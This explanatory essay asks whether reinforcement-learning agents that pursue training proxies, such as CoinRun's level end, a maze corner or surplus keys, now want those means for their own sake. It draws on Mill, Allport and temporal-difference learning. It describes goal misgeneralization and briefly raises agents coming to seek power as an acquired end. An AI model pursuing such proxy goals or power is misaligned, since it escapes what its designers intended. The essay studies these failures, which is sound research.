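# Proxy pursuit in reinforcement-learning agents as evidence that means have become ends

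## The agents, the behaviour and the question

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and a training procedure changes the program so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In new surroundings, some agents remain as skilled as before but pursue something that only accompanied the reward or led to it during training. It is an open question whether such an agent now wants for its own sake what used to be a means, or only responds to the wrong feature of its surroundings and wants nothing.

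The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Videos on the website *Goal Misgeneralization* show an agent trained the same way dodging monsters competently but missing the coin, so the episode runs out of time with no reward.

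In the other case, the agent is a mouse in a maze and the reward is a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training and moved it around afterwards. The mouse could still navigate new mazes, but it tended to go to the upper right corner, where there was no longer any cheese.

### Training by reward

At each step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is the picture on the screen, and takes an action such as moving left or right. The policy, also called the actor, is a neural network that picks the action by turning the picture into a probability for every available action. Training consists of adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pictures into probabilities.

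The game's code computes the reward after each step. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a typical reward scheme for a maze. Reaching the goal object brings a positive reward and ends the episode (one attempt at one maze), while every other step brings a small negative reward, so shorter routes earn more in total. In CoinRun, only the coin gives a reward, and the agent has to make many moves to reach it. A single reward at the end is a poor guide to which moves helped, so training usually adds a value estimator, or critic, a second output that predicts how much reward will follow from the current state.

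Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the value estimator predicted, and less likely when it turned out worse. Write V(s) for the value estimate in state s. If an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the basic measure of how it turned out is

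δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later reward count for less. Suppose the estimate stands at 6 before the agent jumps over an obstacle and at 7 afterwards, and no reward has arrived yet. Then δ is about +1, and the update makes that jump more probable when the screen looks similar. PPO sums these differences over a stretch of steps, giving the later ones less weight, and calls the result the action's advantage, A.

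The algorithm then adjusts the weights, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ within a small margin ε of 1. Once an action's probability has moved that far in the favourable direction, moving it further earns nothing more, so one lucky batch of episodes cannot overturn the whole policy. Training also pulls the value estimates towards the rewards that actually followed. The agent plays again with its altered policy, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of steps.

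This arithmetic doesn't record why an action worked. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a network that heads for coins and one that heads right collect the same rewards, so the rewards give no reason to prefer either. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the general point that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, selecting agents for reaching the goal also selects them for reaching red objects. Turner concludes that reward, in algorithms like PPO, is best understood as a cause that shapes the network. This leaves open whether the trained agent seeks reward, the coin or the right-hand wall.

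In nearly all the tests of interest here, the agent is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, whether or not it gets a reward. Its policy chooses its moves without any input from the value estimator. The networks in the CoinRun and maze experiments were also feedforward, so they kept no memory from one image to the next. When the mouse reaches an empty corner, it therefore cannot learn that the corner no longer gives a reward. A rat could learn this, which matters when comparing the persistence of a trained network with that of an animal.

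### New levels and old regularities

CoinRun and the maze both belong to Procgen, a suite of games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and built to test whether agents learn skills or memorize levels. Code generates each level, varying the terrain, the visual style and where objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents got through the first several and seemed to be making progress, but when the levels came in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game.

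An agent that plays unfamiliar procedurally generated levels well has therefore learned something general. But Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on levels where the position of the coin or the cheese never varied. CoinRun puts its coin at the right-hand end by default. The original maze game puts the cheese at a random spot, so they had to change the generator to keep it in the upper right corner. In the test they let the position of the coin and the cheese vary. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the test situations come from a different range than the training situations did. The end of the level and the upper right corner are proxies, because reaching them coincided with reward in training but can fail to bring reward later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels where the proxy and the rewarded goal differ "distinguishing" levels.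 An agent trained only on non-distinguishing levels may be following the proxy or the rewarded goal, and its training score will look the same either way.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe how two settings of the same network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both do well in training but behave differently in the test. Which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it picks up most readily) and on chance, such as the weights' random starting values.

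### Goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun agent's behaviour is usually called goal misgeneralization, meaning competent behaviour in new conditions that is directed at something other than what was rewarded. Langosco and colleagues took the term from Shah and colleagues, after using "objective robustness failure" in an earlier public version of their work, and the earlier phrase still appears in older discussions. They credit writers in 2019, including Hubinger and co-authors, with perhaps the first explicit statement of the distinction behind the term.

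Shah and colleagues illustrate two ways of failing with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and incurred penalties the whole way. This second failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong end. It differs from the more familiar problem of designers rewarding the wrong thing and getting it, because the reward here contained no mistake.

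Both groups define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path through the new environment looks more like the pursuit of a goal or the output of a fixed mechanism. For a path τ, they compute p_agt(τ), the path's probability averaged over many reward functions an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ), its probability averaged over many fixed policies, which they call devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test while p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable outside very small environments and depends on a prior over objectives that is hard to choose.

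For goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but that its behaviour there fit some other goal and not the intended one. They add that the agent need not represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it, so "goal" in this literature can mean only something that the agent's behaviour fits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) introduces a stronger notion, the internally represented goal, which covers explicitly learned models of reward and any other learned representation that plays a similar part. Showing that an agent misgeneralizes in the behavioural sense does not establish that it has a goal in this stronger sense, let alone that it wants anything.

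### Wanting a thing for itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts a desire as intrinsic if its object is wanted at least partly for its own sake, and as instrumental if its object is wanted as a means to something else. For example, a man may want to swim for its own sake and want to catch the tram because it goes to the pool. If the pool closes for good, his desire to catch the tram ought to lapse. If he still takes the tram after that, he may have grown fond of the ride and now want it for its own sake, or he may have gone to the stop out of habit without thinking about where the tram would take him. Someone watching him board would see the same behaviour in either case.

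Comparing the CoinRun agent to the tram rider assumes that reaching the end of the level was once a means for the agent, which is less obvious than it looks. According to the encyclopedia, an instrumental desire ordinarily comes from conscious or unconscious reasoning, in which someone who already wants q concludes that p would make q more likely. An agent that never wanted the coin, or never connected going right with getting it, never had an instrumental desire to go right. Langosco and colleagues classify the CoinRun agent under "directional proxies" and the maze agent under "location proxies". They reserve "instrumental goals" for a third kind of agent, which keeps gathering keys when it already has more than enough to open every chest, even though only the chests bring reward.

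Machine-learning authors often say "terminal" where philosophers say "intrinsic". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy do so in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, but they study a related problem, in which people mix their own instrumental goals into the reward function and so confuse means with ends there. CoinRun's reward function does not have this flaw, so any such confusion would have to be in the trained network.

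### Five readings

At least five accounts of these agents are available.

1. A former means is now an end. The agent once went to the corner for the sake of the cheese and now goes for the sake of the corner. The corner would be an intrinsified means, something first pursued as a means and now pursued for its own sake. Descriptions of the CoinRun agent in the language of goals lean this way without going the whole distance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, has the agent learning to "go to the end of the level" in place of collecting the coin, which credits it with a goal and leaves open whether that goal was ever a means.

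2. The agent is following a cached value, a stored estimate of how good a state or action is, which it uses without working out the consequences afresh. Going right still counts as good only because of what used to come of it, and the entry is out of date. In an agent trained by PPO the obvious place to look for such an estimate is the value estimator. Since the value estimator does not choose the moves of a frozen agent, however, the stored value would have to act through tendencies that it helped to build into the policy during training.

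3. The network responds to a feature that went with reward, and it has no desire at all. On this deflationary reading the proper comparison is an image classifier that has learned to recognize an animal by the usual background, and "feature misgeneralization" would be a better name for the whole phenomenon. A textbook by CeSIA states the view compactly when it says that the model is, for now, better seen as a "behavioral probability distribution", although the same text goes on to say that a model might "care" about a correlated feature, with the verb in quotation marks.

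4. There are several goals, and the context decides between them. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents and found that the same network goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, partly depending on where the cheese lies. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, likewise report agents that pursue a mixture of possible goals, and they suggest that subtle features of the environment select among them. If that is right, "what does this agent want?" may be a badly formed question until someone specifies the maze.

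5. No fact settles which description is right. Langosco and colleagues point out that a CoinRun agent heading for the end of the level might equally be heading for a tall wall that faces left, and Shah and colleagues allow that several goals may fit everything an agent does in a given setting. So far this is only a shortage of evidence, and further tests can reduce it; Langosco and colleagues ran some to separate these two candidates. The fifth reading makes a stronger claim. According to interpretationist theories of desire, a creature has a desire in virtue of behaving so that others can legitimately interpret it as having one. If two interpretations did equally well over everything the agent would ever do, there would on such a theory be nothing left for them to disagree about.

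These accounts partly overlap. An agent with several context-dependent goals could have acquired one as a means and another by responding to a feature that was never a means to anything. Inside a network, a cached value is also hard to distinguish from a response to a correlated feature, because a stored tendency to go right is itself a response to something on the screen.

The first three readings are hard to tell apart because they all predict the behaviour that made these agents famous. An agent that wants the corner for its own sake, one that follows an outdated estimate and one that only responds to a feature will all walk past the cheese. Distinguishing them requires either situations in which they would act differently, such as when a key has stopped being useful, or evidence about what the network computes as the agent heads for the corner and how training history affects what agents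 pursue.

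## What it would be for a means to become an end

People often come to love things they first pursued for some other purpose, and philosophers and psychologists were writing about this long before reinforcement learning existed. The first reading of the CoinRun and maze agents, that a former means is now an end, is based on their idea. Whether the idea fits these agents depends on what the change involves in people and what has to be true of an agent before it can undergo the same change.

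### Mill and Allport

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people also desire virtue, money, power and fame, sometimes with no thought of anything further. He answered that something can begin as a means to happiness and, through association with what it brings, come to be desired for itself. Money is his clearest example. He thought it was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its worth lies in what it will buy. But the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for everything money would buy fade. Power and fame are less clear examples because Mill thought that each also brings some immediate pleasure.

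Mill thought that a lover of money still desired happiness, but that money had become part of that happiness, so that merely having money pleased him and failing to get it made him unhappy. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), objected that Mill's admissions about money and virtue contradict his claim that people desire only pleasure. That dispute is about Mill's theory of value, and his observation about money holds whichever side is right. Mill's way of recognizing the change is harder to apply to a machine. His sign that money has become an end is the pleasure of having it, and the evidence for that pleasure comes from practised self-observation, assisted by observation of others. Researchers can observe a game-playing network only from outside, and nobody knows how to check whether reaching the right-hand wall pleases it.

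Near the end of the chapter, Mill describes how people keep doing from habit many things they first did from a motive, which could be mistaken for a means becoming an end. They may do so without noticing, or even against their deliberate preference, as with harmful indulgences. Mill concludes that we can will from habit what we no longer desire for itself. Continuing to pursue something after the original motive has gone is therefore not enough to show that one wants it.

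In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) called the general phenomenon of means becoming ends "functional autonomy". He was arguing against theories, including Freud's, that say every adult motive comes from a few instincts and still draws its energy from them. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but denied that they continue to depend on them, just as a grown tree is no longer fed by its seed. He called the remaining bond between the old motive and the new "historical, not functional". One of his examples is a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living, and who still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. Another is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even though careful work now puts him at an economic disadvantage.

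Some of Allport's other evidence for functional autonomy in animals is less convincing. He cites rats that learned a habit when hungry and often performed it when full, and rats that learned a long, difficult path to a goal and kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. But a rat may keep to the long path out of old routine, which is what Mill meant by habit, rather than because it has grown fond of the path.

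William McDougall, who derived all motives from instincts, had already objected that if a mechanism for getting something can become a drive of its own, skills should gain driving force as people perfect them. Mostly they don't. People walk and dress, for example, in order to do other things. Allport accepted this and narrowed his claim to skills that people have not yet mastered. A novice motorist has a real urge to master driving, but once he has mastered it, he drives only to serve other motives. Science, art and love, on Allport's account, keep their force because nobody ever completes them.

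This amendment is hard to reconcile with Allport's own example of the rats, and it also makes his idea harder to apply to CoinRun. An agent that has practised running to the end of the level until it hardly ever fails is like the experienced motorist. If Allport is right, that much practice is a reason to expect a routine.

### A proposed mechanism

Some writers on AI risk have extended the idea to machines under the name "intrinsification". They suggest that getting something one wants, such as a purchase, produces a reward signal in the brain, and that the brain associates this signal with money because having money usually coincides with it. The association may strengthen until acquiring money sets off the signal whether or not a purchase follows. They cite experiments suggesting that receiving money can activate the reward system in adults' brains, as pleasant tastes and smells do. Reinforcement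 learning also strengthens whatever brings reward, so an agent might start to seek conditions that often coincide with achieving its goals, even though they were not its original aim. These writers worry that agents might come to seek power in this way, because power helps with so many tasks.

The proposal describes this part as speculative and says that such drift is possible only if agents keep adapting after training. The agents in the maze and CoinRun tests were fixed, so if anything similar happened to them, it must have happened during training.

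The source of the reward also differs. In the story about the brain, money itself begins to trigger the reinforcing signal, so the love of money can sustain itself. In CoinRun, reaching the far wall never begins to produce reward, however many times the agent does it. The nearest counterpart is the agent's value estimate, which can rise for states on the way to a reward. Whether this estimate could reinforce behavior as the brain's signal does depends on how training calculates its updates.

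For the association to form, money only has to coincide with satisfaction; it need not help produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar view, held by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, with a young child who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. If the mother's presence often precedes both, reward-based learning will tend to give the child an intrinsic desire for her presence, whether or not the child has grasped that she is the one who helps. Mill's wording also covers things "otherwise associated with" the satisfaction of our first desires. So even if association explains how someone comes to want a thing for itself, the thing may never have been a means.

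### Correlates, means, habits and ends

Four descriptions are easy to confuse. The end of the level might be a correlate of the reward, present whenever the reward came, or a means to it, something that helped bring it about. The agent might pursue the end of the level from habit or want it for its own sake. The first distinction is about how the game works and the second is about what goes on in the agent, so they can combine in any way. For example, someone can pursue a real means purely from habit or come to want a mere correlate for its own sake.

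Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, argues that to value one thing for the sake of another is to want the first to contribute to the second, and to treat this desire as a reason to acquire the first, protect it and so on. Someone who values a thing for its own sake may do all the same things, but not so that it will contribute to something else. Tenen therefore locates the difference in why people respond as they do, not in the kind of response, which makes it hard to detect from a video of an agent. His account also requires the valuer to endorse the desire on reflection. He allows animals and small children only an incomplete form of valuing one thing for the sake of another, and this would be the most that a maze-running network could have.

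One of Tenen's examples shows why correlates need a category separate from means. A miner values a canary as a sign that the air is safe, but the canary does nothing to make it safe. In a game, researchers can easily test whether something helps cause a result or only indicates it by changing only that thing.

In the game that Langosco and colleagues built, a key is a means to opening a chest. The agent can open a chest by touching it only while carrying a key, and opening the chest uses up the key. Reaching a chest without a key earns no reward. The key is roughly like money, which is a means to what it buys, although a key becomes useless once every chest is open.

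The top-right corner, where the cheese lay in training, is only a correlate of the reward. Reaching the corner brings no reward if the cheese is gone, and the cheese brings the same reward if it is moved elsewhere. Going to the corner was nevertheless a means of getting the cheese, and in the training mazes it always worked. Allport's sailor is in the same position. He earned his living by going to sea, but the sea itself, as Allport says, was merely a stimulus associated with satisfying his needs.

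The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is the same kind of case as the corner, with one complication. Langosco and colleagues found that "move right" described their agent better than "move to the wall". Moving right is an action, and in training it was a means because it took the agent to the coin. But we would also expect a habit to produce the same constant movement. If the agent's target is a direction rather than a place, it is harder to say what the agent would want for its own sake, unless it is the running itself.

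Wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means are not the only possibilities. The encyclopedia also describes realizer desires, in which someone wants one thing because it would be an instance of another thing they want. Someone who wants to be civil may want not to shout at a noisy neighbour because keeping quiet is a way of being civil, not a tool for producing civility. Similarly, if the CoinRun agent had somehow come to want to finish levels, it might treat reaching the far end as finishing, rather than as a sign or cause of finishing. Nothing shows that the agent has such a desire.

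### Whose means?

A means can become an end only for an agent that has used it as a means. A key can open a chest even if nobody cares about the chest, so the fact that one thing leads to another is not enough. At first, the agent wants M because it believes M leads to E. Later, the same agent wants M even where M does not lead to E. It need not have lost interest in E, and for a long period in between it may want M on both grounds. In the encyclopedia's example, a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. During that period, nobody can tell from his conduct how much each ground contributes unless a case arises where only one of them applies.

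In CoinRun, the earlier stage would require an agent that wanted the coin, or the reward that came with it, and went right for that reason. The fact that the reward was for the coin does not establish that there was such a stage. The coin's special status lies in the reward function, which the experimenters wrote, and the network only had to produce behaviour that ended at the coin. It could get from random starting weights to that behaviour by strengthening a tendency to go right, without the coin ever mattering to it. In that case, reaching the end of the level was a means only relative to the training reward, and no means of the agent's has become an end, because the agent never used it as a means.

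Several writers have noted that it matters whose means becomes the end. *Subgoal stomp*, a reference entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the replacement of a final goal by one of its subgoals. The entry distinguishes two cases. In the first, an agent's own subgoal takes over, as when a person sets out to get rich in order to live well and becomes a workaholic who cares only about money. In the second, a designer mistakenly gives a system one of the designer's subgoals as its final goal, as when a manager pays a bonus for every bug that staff find and fix, and the engineers collaborate to produce bugs that are easy to find. The mixed-up reward functions that Marklund and colleagues study also belong to the second case.

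CoinRun fits neither description, since its reward contained no mistake and there is no sign that the agent ever had the coin as its goal. Human evolution, another example in the same entry, is a better match. Desires for health or status helped our ancestors reproduce, but humans do not have genetic fitness as a goal. The LessWrong entry counts this as a subgoal stomp only if one regards evolution as an optimization process, and adds that evolution is not an agent.

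*Terminal Value*, an entry on the technical AI safety site Alignment Forum, says loosely that values that were instrumental to fitness "have become" humans' terminal values. This is a fair summary of the species' history, but no individual begins life wanting food for the sake of future descendants and later forgets the descendants. The entry is stricter about machines and doesn't count the makers' purpose among a system's own terminal values. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans who care about food and love more than about the number of their descendants. If that comparison is apt, the agents acquired an end that served the training criterion, but they never changed as the miser does, from wanting something as a means to wanting it as an end.

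Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, takes an extreme version of the outside view, treating AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment, as a bed gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. On this view, a goal is "instrumental" in relation to an end that somebody has imposed. This works as a description of what an agent is for, but it can't support the claim that a means has become an end for the agent. People can change a bed's function by using it as a shelf, so a change of function doesn't show that an agent's motives have changed.

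One reply to this argument is that the agent may really have wanted the coin early in training and lost interest later. This is possible, because the coin was always at the far end in training and the change would not have affected the rewards. But the finished agent's behaviour is not evidence that it happened. Another reply is that perhaps the network and its training procedure, taken together, wanted the coin, since this whole system responds to coins by changing the weights. Whether responding in this way amounts to wanting depends on which theory of desire is correct. Even if it does, that system includes a training procedure that is no longer running when the frozen agent goes past the coin, so the earlier desire and the later one would not straightforwardly belong to the same agent.

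The argument counts against the claim that a former means is now an end, but it leaves open whether the agent wants to reach the end of the level for its own sake. Schroeder's child can come to want its mother's presence without ever having seen her as useful, and an agent might come to want a corner in the same way. Evidence for the weaker claim that an agent wants something for its own sake therefore does not support the claim that a means has become an end.

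An argument on LessWrong gives another reason to doubt that a capable agent would let its means turn into ends. An agent that wants E will do worse at achieving E if it starts to want M instead, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would guard its goals against the change. But we have no reason to think that a small network that picks moves from a picture has such foresight. Some people, who have more of it, still become misers and want money for its own sake.

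### The marks of an intrinsified means

If an agent that once wanted M as a means to E now wants M for its own sake, we should be able to observe four things. The agent pursues M even when M no longer leads to E. It keeps doing so after further learning. It finds new routes to M when the old ones fail. At an earlier stage, its pursuit of M depended on E.

The miser and the banker who misses the sea both keep pursuing something they no longer need. A test for this is fair only if the agent can tell that M has stopped working. A passenger who has not heard that the pool is closed still takes the tram to swim, so his trip is no evidence that he likes trams. The maze test meets this condition, at least in principle, because the cheese is on the screen in its new position. But continued pursuit is weak evidence on its own, because habit and the cached-value and feature readings also predict it.

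If the pursuit stops, this counts against intrinsification, though not conclusively. Tenen points out that people may value an heirloom for its own sake, but only if it is connected with a particular relative. Someone who learned that the family's ring came from a shop last year might stop caring about it, but he could still have valued it for its own sake before. An agent might likewise want corners for their own sake, but only in mazes that contain cheese. That would be an odd desire, but experimenters who tested the agent only by removing the cheese would mistake it for an instrumental one.

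A lasting motive, unlike a conditioned reflex, survives further learning. As Allport notes, a dog that salivates at a bell soon stops unless food sometimes follows. A frozen agent can't unlearn its behaviour, so running past the coin in a thousand episodes is no more evidence of a strong motive than doing so once, though it does show how reliably the same weights produce the same behaviour. Experimenters could resume training with the coin in random places, but the algorithm should in time weaken any behaviour that reduces reward, whether or not a desire lies behind it. The miser's love of money is renewed by the pleasure it gives him, but nothing comparable renews the agent's tendency to go right once the coin is elsewhere. Retraining could at most provide some evidence of a motive, if heading for M took much longer to disappear than an equally practised routine.

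New routes matter because a habit is usually a habit of doing something in a particular way. Allport complained that theories built on stimulus and response cannot explain why a motive, once aroused, overcomes obstacles and restrains conflicting impulses. His own rats on the long path do poorly by this standard. The maze agent does better, since the mouse must often reach the corner by a path it has never run. This rules out a memorized series of turns, but training could still have built a general skill of steering towards the upper right without any desire behind it.

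A more demanding test would require a kind of route that the agent never needed in training. Suppose the only way to the far end of a CoinRun level began with a long stretch to the left. An agent that only tended to move right would get stuck at the start, while one that had the goal of reaching the end of the level should turn round. Reaching the end would be evidence of that goal, but getting stuck would not rule it out, because an agent may want something and lack the skill to get it.

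The earlier stage of dependence is the mark that people most often take for granted. It is usually easy to establish in human beings, because the miser can remember being poor. Allport thought psychologists should study motives in their present structure, but if the tie to the old motive is only historical, that structure may hold no trace of it. With a network, experimenters would have to save copies during training and test each one. If an early copy of the mouse followed the cheese when it moved, and a later copy went to the empty corner, that would be initial evidence that a means had become an end. For the key-collecting agents, the early copy would have to stop gathering keys once it had enough for the chests.

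The table sets out which marks each explanation leads one to expect.

| Explanation of the pursuit of M | Continues when M is useless | Survives further learning | Finds new routes | Once depended on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent still wants M as a means | No, once it can tell | No | Yes | Yes, and still does |
| Habit | Yes, for a time | Fades | Rarely | Usually |
| Response to a correlate, with no desire | Yes | Until retraining removes it | As far as trained skill reaches | No |
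| The agent wanted M for itself from the start | Yes | Longer than a habit | Yes | No |
| Intrinsified means | Yes | Longer than a habit | Yes | Yes |

An agent that wanted the corner from the start of training and one that wanted the cheese first and the corner later differ only in their history. Experimenters cannot tell which of the two they have from the finished agent's behaviour, however many new mazes they test it in.

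## How training by reward stores the value of a means

In many games, picking up a key gives no reward, but agents trained by reward learn to pick up keys because keys lead to something that is rewarded. By the end of training, some mechanism in the agent makes it head for the key. Whether a means has become an end depends partly on what that mechanism is and what would later change it.

The classic account is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that comes after it. Sutton (1988) illustrated it with weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and a 75% chance when asked on Tuesday. A temporal-difference method immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday, while a conventional method waits for Saturday's outcome. An agent can learn the value of a key in the same way, because its predicted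 reward rises once it has one.

### The update rule

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest version. The agent keeps an estimated value V for every state, and after each step it revises the value of the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way and γ is the discount factor. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error δ, which PPO also uses to judge actions. It is the difference between the old estimate and r + γV(s′), which is usually a better estimate because it takes the latest step into account. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. A state that ends the episode always has a value of 0.

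Suppose an agent stands by a key, takes it for a reward of 0, and then opens a chest for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the values of both states start at 0. In the first episode, the key state's value stays at 0 because the chest state's value is still 0 when the agent takes the key. Opening the chest then raises the chest state's value to 0.5. In the second episode, the key state's value becomes 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225, and the chest state's value rises to 0.75. In the third, the key state's value becomes 0.225 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225] = 0.45. After many episodes, the chest state's value settles at 1 and the key state's value at 0.9, the chest's reward discounted by one step.

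Suppose the chests are empty from then on, but the agent keeps taking keys and opening chests. The table shows both values as the agent learns from zero and then as it unlearns.

| Episode | Key state, chest pays 1 | Chest state, chest pays 1 | Key state, chest empty | Chest state, chest empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
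| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The key state keeps its value of 0.9 after the first empty chest. When the agent takes the key in that episode, it still values the chest at 1, so there is no error to correct. The error comes one step later, when the chest turns out to be empty, and it lowers only the chest state's value, to 0.5. In the next episode, taking the key leads to this lower-valued state, and the key state's value drops to 0.675. With this rule, each extra step between the key and the chest would delay that drop by another episode.

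The table also does not record that the 0.9 came from chests. An agent with only this table cannot work out that the key is useless when the chests are empty, and has to find out by taking more keys.

### Planning and caching

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls this kind of storage "caching" and contrasts it with tree search. In tree search, the agent predicts the immediate result of each possible action, then the results of the actions that could follow, and so on until it reaches an outcome. Such an agent values the key by predicting that it leads to the chest and then predicting what the chest contains. If the predicted contents change, the value it gives the key changes too.

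Caching is less flexible than tree search but takes much less computation, since it only looks up a stored number, while searching a deep tree takes time and memory and can go wrong at each step. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both systems and, for each action, relies on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of that action's value. In their simulations, tree search gave less uncertain estimates early in training because it could apply each new experience to every estimate at once. After long training, caching had the advantage for an action two steps from the reward, partly because they assumed that each further step of search adds some error. Tree search kept its advantage for the action right before the reward, and also when the task offered two actions leading to two different rewards. They designed the model to explain why well-trained rats may keep pressing a lever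 for food they no longer want, and it suggests that long practice on a simple task favours caching.

A thought experiment with three agents illustrates how caching differs from wanting a means for its own sake. All three have learned to fetch keys, but the chests are now empty. Each can go for the key or leave by a door worth 0.5.

A planner that learns the chest is worth 0 works out that the key leading to it is also worth 0, so it takes the door at once.

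An agent with a cached value still goes for the key even if someone has told it about the chests. As Daw and colleagues note, cached values don't change, even when the agent knows the outcome has changed, until it experiences the action producing the new outcome. This agent values the key at 0.9 after one empty chest and 0.675 after two. After the third, the value is 0.45, less than the door's, and the agent switches to the door. It then stops visiting the key, so the estimate may stay at 0.45 indefinitely.

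For the last agent, keys are an end in themselves. We can represent this in the update rule by counting the key itself as a reward of 0.9 in the agent's own evaluation and adding nothing for the chest. The error on taking a key is then always 0.9 + 0 − 0.9 = 0, so the agent never stops taking keys, however many empty chests it opens.

How quickly these agents give up therefore distinguishes them, provided they can keep learning. Finding new routes is less reliable evidence. Daw and colleagues point out that reinforcement-learning systems commonly search part of the way and then use cached values for the rest. Such an agent could plan an unfamiliar path to a key, get around obstacles it had never met, and still be using an outdated value for the key. It would look very much like an agent that values keys as ends, until repeatedly reaching keys without reward lowered the cached value.

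Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, treat acquiring a cached value as nearly the same thing as acquiring a new goal. They use the term "motivation drift" for what happens when things that predict reward become reinforcing themselves, as in the pursuit of money. They suggest that one way to prevent this in a machine is to run through the whole chain of predictions every time instead of letting any intermediate step acquire value. They warn that this takes far more computation and requires the designers to specify the final goal exactly.

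The key example gives a reason to distinguish a cached value from wanting something for itself, because a cached value falls when what it predicted stops coming. Herd and colleagues borrow another case from an earlier author that is harder to explain by caching alone. A Christian who once helped the poor for the sake of an afterlife loses his faith but still believes in helping them. They think that helping acquired value through its association with the religious goal, and that people in this position find new justifications for what they already value. If helping has lasting value for him without the old reason, he is more like the agent that wants keys for themselves. But he may also get some other satisfaction from helping, in which case he could be learning in the ordinary way from a reward that never stopped.

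### Can an estimate act as a reward?

In the story about money and the brain, money itself comes to trigger the reinforcing signal, and a value estimate can do something similar during training. Suppose the agent reaches a key from an unfamiliar corridor that it values at 0. The key state is worth 0.9, so the prediction error for that step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. Although the agent has received no reward, an algorithm that reinforces actions by their prediction errors will make the agent more likely to walk to the key again.

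If the chest turns out to be empty, though, a negative error follows. Taking the key produces an error of 0, and opening the chest produces an error of −1. *Temporal-Difference Learning* shows that if the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the errors add up in a simple way:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G − V(s₀)

where G is the discounted reward that the agent actually received from the start and V(s₀) is its first estimate. In this case, 0.81 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−1) = 0. The estimates in between cancel out, so the key's value cannot provide any lasting extra reinforcement for the whole route.

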